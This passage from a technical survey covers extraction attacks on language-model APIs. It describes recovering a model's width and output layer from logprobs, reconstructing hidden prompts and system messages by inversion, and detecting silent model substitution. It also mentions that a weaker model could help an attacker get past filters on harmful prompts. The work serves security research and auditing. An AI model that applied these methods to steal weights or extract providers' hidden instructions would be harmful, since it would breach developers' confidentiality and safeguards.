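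Full rankings also leak the last layer. An attacker can replace each logit with its rank and calculate singular values as before to recover the width and a rough copy of the output matrix. This agrees with Boyle and colleagues' experiment, in which sorted random numbers revealed the width. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that an API return only as many top tokens as the model's width, which is enough to identify the model but too few for a good copy of the layer. Such a limit would itself reveal the width, and it is hundreds of times the 20 tokens that commercial APIs usually return.

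### Detecting silent changes from a few logprobs

All these signatures need far more data than most customers can get. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect companies that charge for one model and serve a cheaper one. They considered the subspace test but called it impractical because no well-known provider returned full logprobs. Model substitution is a realistic concern, since *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not match the published weights.

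In a simpler test, an auditor who can run the advertised model compares its logprobs with the five to twenty that the API returns. The two sets should nearly match if the provider is serving that model. Cai and colleagues found this the strongest of the software tests they tried, but the logprobs also varied with the hardware and software used to run the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), which describes a text-only audit, similarly warns that an honest provider's choice of temperature or default prompt can look like a model substitution.

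*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* needs no reference copy because it compares an API's outputs with its own earlier ones. The method sends the letter "x" several times, requests one token each time, and averages the logprob of each token that appears in the results. It later repeats this and measures how far the averages have moved. To judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, it repeatedly shuffles the two sets of answers together and remeasures the difference.

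The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models, some of which differed from the original by one step of fine-tuning. The table compares it with two methods that use only text. The score is the probability that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5. The cost is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Score | Cost per year |
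|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in overall accuracy.

The researchers then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. None affected the 19 OpenAI services. No provider confirmed a change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a provider that wanted to evade it could easily recognise a prompt consisting of "x". It also requires logprobs, which only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned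 on request.

For APIs that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects model changes using prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. If a small update separates their logits by 0.01, the odds between them shift by only 1% at a temperature of 1, but from even to about 22,000 to 1 at a temperature of 0.001. The auditor finds such prompts by sending random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services. The test performed about as well as methods that use logprobs, and cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

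### Recovering hidden prompts

Logprobs also depend on the prompt, including any part that the customer cannot see. Morris and colleagues had reconstructed prompts from the probabilities of a single token. Some parts of a prompt affect the model's predictions only later in the answer, so *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* uses the output subspace to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities of many tokens.

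For a model of width h, the differences between h + 1 logprobs are usually enough to determine the hidden vector, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. For gpt-3.5-turbo, an attacker needs around 4,600 logprobs per token instead of about 100,000, so 21 tokens take fewer logprobs than one did before. The attacker then trains a second language model to reconstruct the prompt from the sequence of recovered vectors.

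The table shows how often this method exactly recovered a prompt given to Llama 2 Chat, using 64 tokens of the answer. Only the first row uses the kind of prompts the second model was trained on.

| Prompts | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 23% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 60% |
| Conversations about helpfulness and harm | 7% | 13% |

The method was much worse at recovering system messages, the hidden instructions a developer would most want to protect. On a scale where 100 means all the words match, it scored 89 for general instructions but 38 and 34 on two collections of system messages. The researchers attribute this to training that discourages models from revealing system messages.

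The information needed to recover a prompt is probably present. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost always produce different hidden vectors, and gives a procedure for recovering a prompt exactly. But the procedure requires the true hidden vector at every position in the prompt and a way to calculate the vectors that other tokens would have produced, and an API customer has neither.

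The learned method also works poorly on models other than the one it was trained on. When trained on Llama 2 and tested on Mistral 7B, it scored 38 on general instructions, while a method that uses only the answer's text scored 61. An attacker would therefore want to train it on the target's own outputs. The researchers trained it on about 2 million prompts. With 16 tokens per answer and 4,600 logprobs per token, repeating this on gpt-3.5-turbo would take about 150 billion logprobs.

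## How the earlier attacks and logit leakage compare

Stealing a language model's last layer is closely related to the 2016 attack in which Tramèr and colleagues solved for the weights of a regression. The main difference is that the attacker cannot see the layer's inputs.

### The same equation with a hidden input

In a softmax regression, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is

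ln(pᵢ / p₁) = (wᵢ − w₁)·x + (βᵢ − β₁)

The attacker chose x and can calculate the left side from the answer, so the equation is linear in the unknown differences. The 2016 model that predicted race had 5 classes and 105 features, so there are 4 × 106 = 424 unknown differences. Each answer gives four equations, so 106 independent queries are enough in exact arithmetic.

Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the equations had no analytic solution, so they fitted the probabilities numerically, using up to 530 queries. Their copy was still imperfect after 265 queries, probably because of the solver, since 265 answers contain more than enough information to recover the model.

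The same applies to their largest target, the face-recognition model, which takes images of 10,304 pixels and distinguishes 40 people. They sent 41,216 queries, and each answer contained 40 probabilities. They counted only one equation per query, so they called the system, with its 412,160 unknowns, under-determined. If they had taken logarithms, 10,305 independent queries would have been enough, and an ordinary computer could have solved the equations in minutes instead of the ten hours their solver took.

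When the service rounds its scores, the logarithms of small probabilities become less accurate. Rounding a probability of 0.000014 to 0.00001 changes its logarithm by 0.34, while rounding a probability near 0.4 to five decimals barely changes its logarithm. A method that fits the probabilities instead gives less weight to the tiny ones, so it may work better on real APIs.

The last layer of a language model obeys nearly the same equation:

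ln(pᵢ / p₁) = (wᵢ − w₁)·g

The hidden vector g replaces x, but the attacker does not know g. Each term is now a product of two unknowns, so many combinations of values give the same logits. The table below gives the logits of a model with three tokens and a width of 2 for two prompts, whose hidden vectors are (1, 2) and (3, 1).

| Token | True row of W | Row of WG | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 |
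|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | 4 | 7 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| C | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 |

An attacker who knew the hidden vectors could solve w₁ + 2w₂ = 4 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 7 to get A's true row, (2, 1). Without them, the rows in the third column are just as good. They come from multiplying W by

G = [1 1; 0 1]

(the semicolon separates the rows), and they give the same logits if the hidden vectors are (−1, 2) and (2, 1). For token A and prompt 1, for example, 2 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 4. Any other invertible G would work too.

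The attack can make progress despite this because each new prompt adds more equations than unknowns. In a regression, a new query adds equations and no unknowns. In a language model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, a new prompt adds 32,000 logits and 4,096 unknowns, a surplus of 27,904 equations. After 4,096 prompts, the total surplus equals the number of entries in W minus the number in G. The attacker therefore needs about as many answers as the layer has inputs, as with a regression, and a few more to confirm the width. For the digit classifier with ten logits and 128 hidden neurons, each answer would add 118 more unknowns than equations.

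An attacker could determine G from the true hidden vectors for enough independent prompts. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had these vectors in 2021 because their targets used a public encoder.

A ReLU network has much less freedom of this kind. The attacker's copy may rescale or reorder the neurons, but it usually cannot mix two of them together, because each one bends the output at a different point. The non-linear step therefore lets the attacker identify individual neurons. A language model has no such step between its hidden vector and its logits, so the attacker cannot determine the original axes from the logits.

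### The attacks side by side

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues distinguish algebraic attacks, which exploit the target model's mathematical structure, from learning-based attacks, which train a copy on the target's outputs. In the table, "exact" means that an algebraic attack's result would have no error if the arithmetic were perfect and the attack's assumptions held.

| Attack | What it takes | What the attacker must know | What the API must return | Type of result | What the cost grows with | Largest target |
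|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solving | Weights of a regression | Type of model | Scores | Exact | Number of features | 412,160 weights |
| Path-finding | Decision tree | Features and their ranges | Scores that identify leaves | Exact | At worst, square of the number of leaves | 318 leaves |
| Zero gradient | λ | Training data, algorithm and weights | Weights, or scores that reveal them | Exact | Size of the training data | 529 features |
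| Classifier of classifiers | Architecture and training settings | Range of likely designs | Scores, or labels for crafted inputs | Statistical | Number of reference models | ImageNet classifiers (family only) |
| Substitute training | Behaviour | Suitable inputs | Labels or text | Statistical | Breadth of the task and accuracy wanted | Commercial language models (alleged) |
| Reconstruction from the input | All weights, up to changes that queries cannot detect | Architecture | Precise scores, or many labels | Exact | Width and, above all, depth | 100,480 weights (ReLU network); 1,049,088 (one transformer block) |
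| Width from logits | Hidden dimension | Vocabulary | Logprobs with a logit bias, or tokens at a higher cost | Exact | Square of the width | gpt-3.5-turbo |
| Last layer from logits | W up to G | Vocabulary | As above | Exact | Width × vocabulary | babbage; 262 million weights in an open model |

The copy of the largest regression produced probabilities that differed from the target's by around 0.001. The figure of 262 million weights is for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, whose logits the researchers could read directly.

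The last-layer attack needs one output value per unknown parameter, as does the attack on a logistic regression. A logistic regression with d + 1 unknowns takes d + 1 scores. A last layer of width h and vocabulary size v has hv weights and takes hv logits, v from each of h prompts. The language-model attack needs millions of queries because the layer is so large and the API returns only a few logits at a time.

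The two statistical attacks seem to require little knowledge of the target, but they depend on other models. The classifier of classifiers needs a large collection of similar models, and substitutes for language tasks need a good starting model, such as the public BERT that Krishna and colleagues used. More queries alone cannot make a statistical result exact, because the collected models may be unlike the target and the substitute may behave differently from the target on inputs the attacker did not query.

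### Two kinds of stolen hyperparameter

Both λ and the width are hyperparameters, since the developer or a tuning procedure chooses them and training does not adjust them. Unlike the width, λ describes how a model was trained, and two models with different values of λ can have identical weights. Such models give identical answers, so no number of queries can tell them apart. To recover λ, Wang and Gong therefore need the training data and the algorithm as well as the weights.

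The width limits what the finished model can output, so an attacker can find it from the outputs alone, without knowing how the model was trained or whether training reached a minimum. But the outputs reveal the number of dimensions in use, which can be lower than the number the developer chose, as it was for GPT-2 Small.

Wang and Gong left network architecture, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and batch size to future work. The 2024 attacks recover part of the architecture, but their method has almost nothing in common with Wang and Gong's, which sets a gradient to zero.

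An estimate of λ can be off by one part in 10,000, since λ can be any positive number, but a model's width is a whole number, so a clear enough drop in the singular values gives it exactly.

An attacker can recover a model's weights by equation solving and then use them to steal λ. Weights from the last-layer attack are poorly suited to that second step, even if the attacker has the training data. Suppose a model has a width of 1 and G is 2, so the recovered weights are twice the true ones and the hidden values are half their true size. The calculated gradient of the loss is then half its correct value, and the gradient of an L2 penalty is double. Dividing the first by the second gives a quarter of the true λ. If G were only a rotation, lengths would not change and the estimate would be correct. Recovering a large model's last layer up to a rotation is possible in principle but, as with the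 ellipse, takes too many resources in practice.

### Starting from the input or from the output

A regression has only one layer, so the attacker knows that layer's input and sees its output. In a deep network, the attacker knows the input to the first layer and sees the output of the last, but doesn't have both for any single layer.

Attacks on ReLU networks work forward from the known input, one layer at a time. If every step succeeds, the attacker recovers the whole network, but the method requires tiny changes to the input, which a language model's tokens do not allow.

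Carlini and colleagues call this approach bottom-up and their own top-down. Their attack uses the visible output of the last layer without knowing that layer's input. The prompts only need to be varied enough for the hidden vectors to point in every direction, and the number of layers that produced those vectors doesn't matter. Extraction could therefore move directly from networks with thousands or millions of weights to commercial models, without solving any of the problems that had held back the earlier attacks.

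Because the attack starts at the output, it has no obvious second step. After recovering WG, the attacker can calculate the hidden vector for any prompt, up to the unknown G. This vector is the output of the layers below, but their inputs and weights are both still unknown. The last layer's inputs and weights were also unknown, but the attacker could recover them up to G because the layer is linear and has far more logits than hidden dimensions. The layers below are non-linear, and their outputs are usually no wider than their inputs.

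Carlini and colleagues also describe the earlier exact attacks as all-or-nothing, because their goal is to steal an entire model. They suggest that stealing partial information is more practical. The width is an extreme case of partial information, since it is one number and a model can have billions of parameters. Still, a company that withholds its model's architecture has chosen to keep the width secret.

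### Learning a whole model from its logits

Logits might eventually reveal much more about a model's behaviour without revealing any more of its weights. In the earlier four-token example, the logits for one prompt were a combination of those for two others, but only for the next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that similar relations hold approximately as the text continues.

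Researchers built a large matrix with one row for each opening text and one column for each pairing of a continuation with a possible next token. Each entry is the centred logit of that token after the opening and the continuation. For a wide range of open models, a matrix of relatively low rank approximated this one well. The shape of the last layer does not explain this structure, because a model's width limits its logits from the start, while the structure was missing from an untrained version of OLMo-1b and appeared early in training. So a provider that removed the bottleneck in the last layer would not necessarily remove the structure.

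The researchers then generated text from a prompt by combining the model's logits for other prompts made of randomly shuffled tokens. At each step, they gave the model every shuffled prompt followed by the text so far, took a weighted sum of the resulting logits, and drew the next token from it. For 50 prompts and 15 tokens at a time, the results were closer to the real model's predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint were. But the experiment still needed the real prompt, because finding the weights required querying the model on that prompt followed by nonsense. Golowich and colleagues suggest that a different, weaker model might supply the weights, which could help an attacker get past filters on harmful prompts.

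This structure has also led to proofs about model stealing. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for stealing a class of simple models whose probabilities have low rank. The class includes hidden Markov models, an older statistical method for predicting sequences. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) requires only that the logits have approximately low rank, which is closer to how real language models behave. Its algorithm uses logit queries to build a model that generates text with nearly the same probabilities as the target, in time polynomial in the rank, vocabulary size and text length.

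The result copies the target's behaviour, as a substitute does, but with a mathematical guarantee. This guarantee depends on choosing the queries and seeing the logits. Golowich and colleagues show that models with low logit rank can express the noisy parity problem, which is believed to be hard to learn from samples. If so, no efficient method can learn every such model from its text alone.

Nobody has yet shown that the algorithm can copy a useful commercial model. The permitted error grows with the rank, vocabulary size and text length, so for a vocabulary of 100,000 it may be too large for the guarantee to be useful unless the low-rank approximation is extremely good. The algorithm also needs logits that commercial APIs no longer provide cheaply. Still, the guarantee is a reason to think that full logits could be more dangerous than the last-layer attack suggests.

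### How much the leak matters

Finlayson and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the leak's benefits for accountability outweighed its harm to providers, and they preferred to see it as a feature. They acknowledged that cheaper full outputs would help people copy models or recover hidden prompts, but argued that these threats already existed and would merely become more efficient.

That is not very reassuring in general, because efficiency often decides whether an attack is worth carrying out. For copying a model, though, their argument holds. With their shortcut, getting the full list of probabilities for one token takes about 800 queries, or 0.4 cents at the prices they assumed. Doing this for every token of a 500-token answer would cost about $2. An ordinary request returns the whole answer as text for a small fraction of that, so the text alone is better value for most distillation.

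Carlini and colleagues worried more about the attacks that might follow theirs than about the theft of the last layer itself. They did not expect to steal an entire production model, but wanted to show that extraction was more than an academic concern. In a blog post about the paper, they wrote that most people, including themselves, had dismissed extraction attacks as impractical. When asked if the attack could be extended to a whole model, they answered "Probably not", but they expected that other practical attacks would come.

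The two groups agree about the immediate harm but differ somewhat in how they describe the same measurement. Carlini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could study a provider's fine-tuning service by checking whether the last layer changes. Finlayson and colleagues propose the same check as a way for customers to monitor updates. A provider cannot easily allow one use and prevent the other, since the queries are identical.

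Later work gives each side only partial support. Researchers have recovered the number format of GPT-3.5's logits, found the constant that softmax removes, and estimated the width of open models without using a logit bias. Recovering a second layer of a commercial language model would matter most to a provider, but no published attack appears to have done so, and Khilar's 2026 analysis suggests that logits may not contain enough information for this.

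The case for accountability has held up somewhat better, though mostly for reasons that don't involve the output subspace. The tracking study that found 37 suspected changes in commercial services, for example, needed only a few logprobs for a single token. Most of the benefit to customers so far has come from ordinary logprobs, which a provider can offer without letting a logit bias affect them. This weakens the argument for leaving the 2024 leak open. It also means that withdrawing logprobs altogether, as Google did for its newer Gemini models, takes more away from customers than is needed to close the leak.

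Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs pose a greater threat than distillation. In 2024, they thought that stealing or distilling a model was generally no cheaper than training one. If the 2026 allegations against Chinese companies are accurate, several developers have since found distillation worth doing on a huge scale. Distillation transfers useful abilities, while a model's last layer alone cannot answer questions, so distillation is clearly the larger threat to a provider's revenue at present. However, it does not reveal the model's width or show whether the provider has replaced the model. For those purposes, a customer can learn more from the logits for trivial prompts such as "x" than from many well-written answers.
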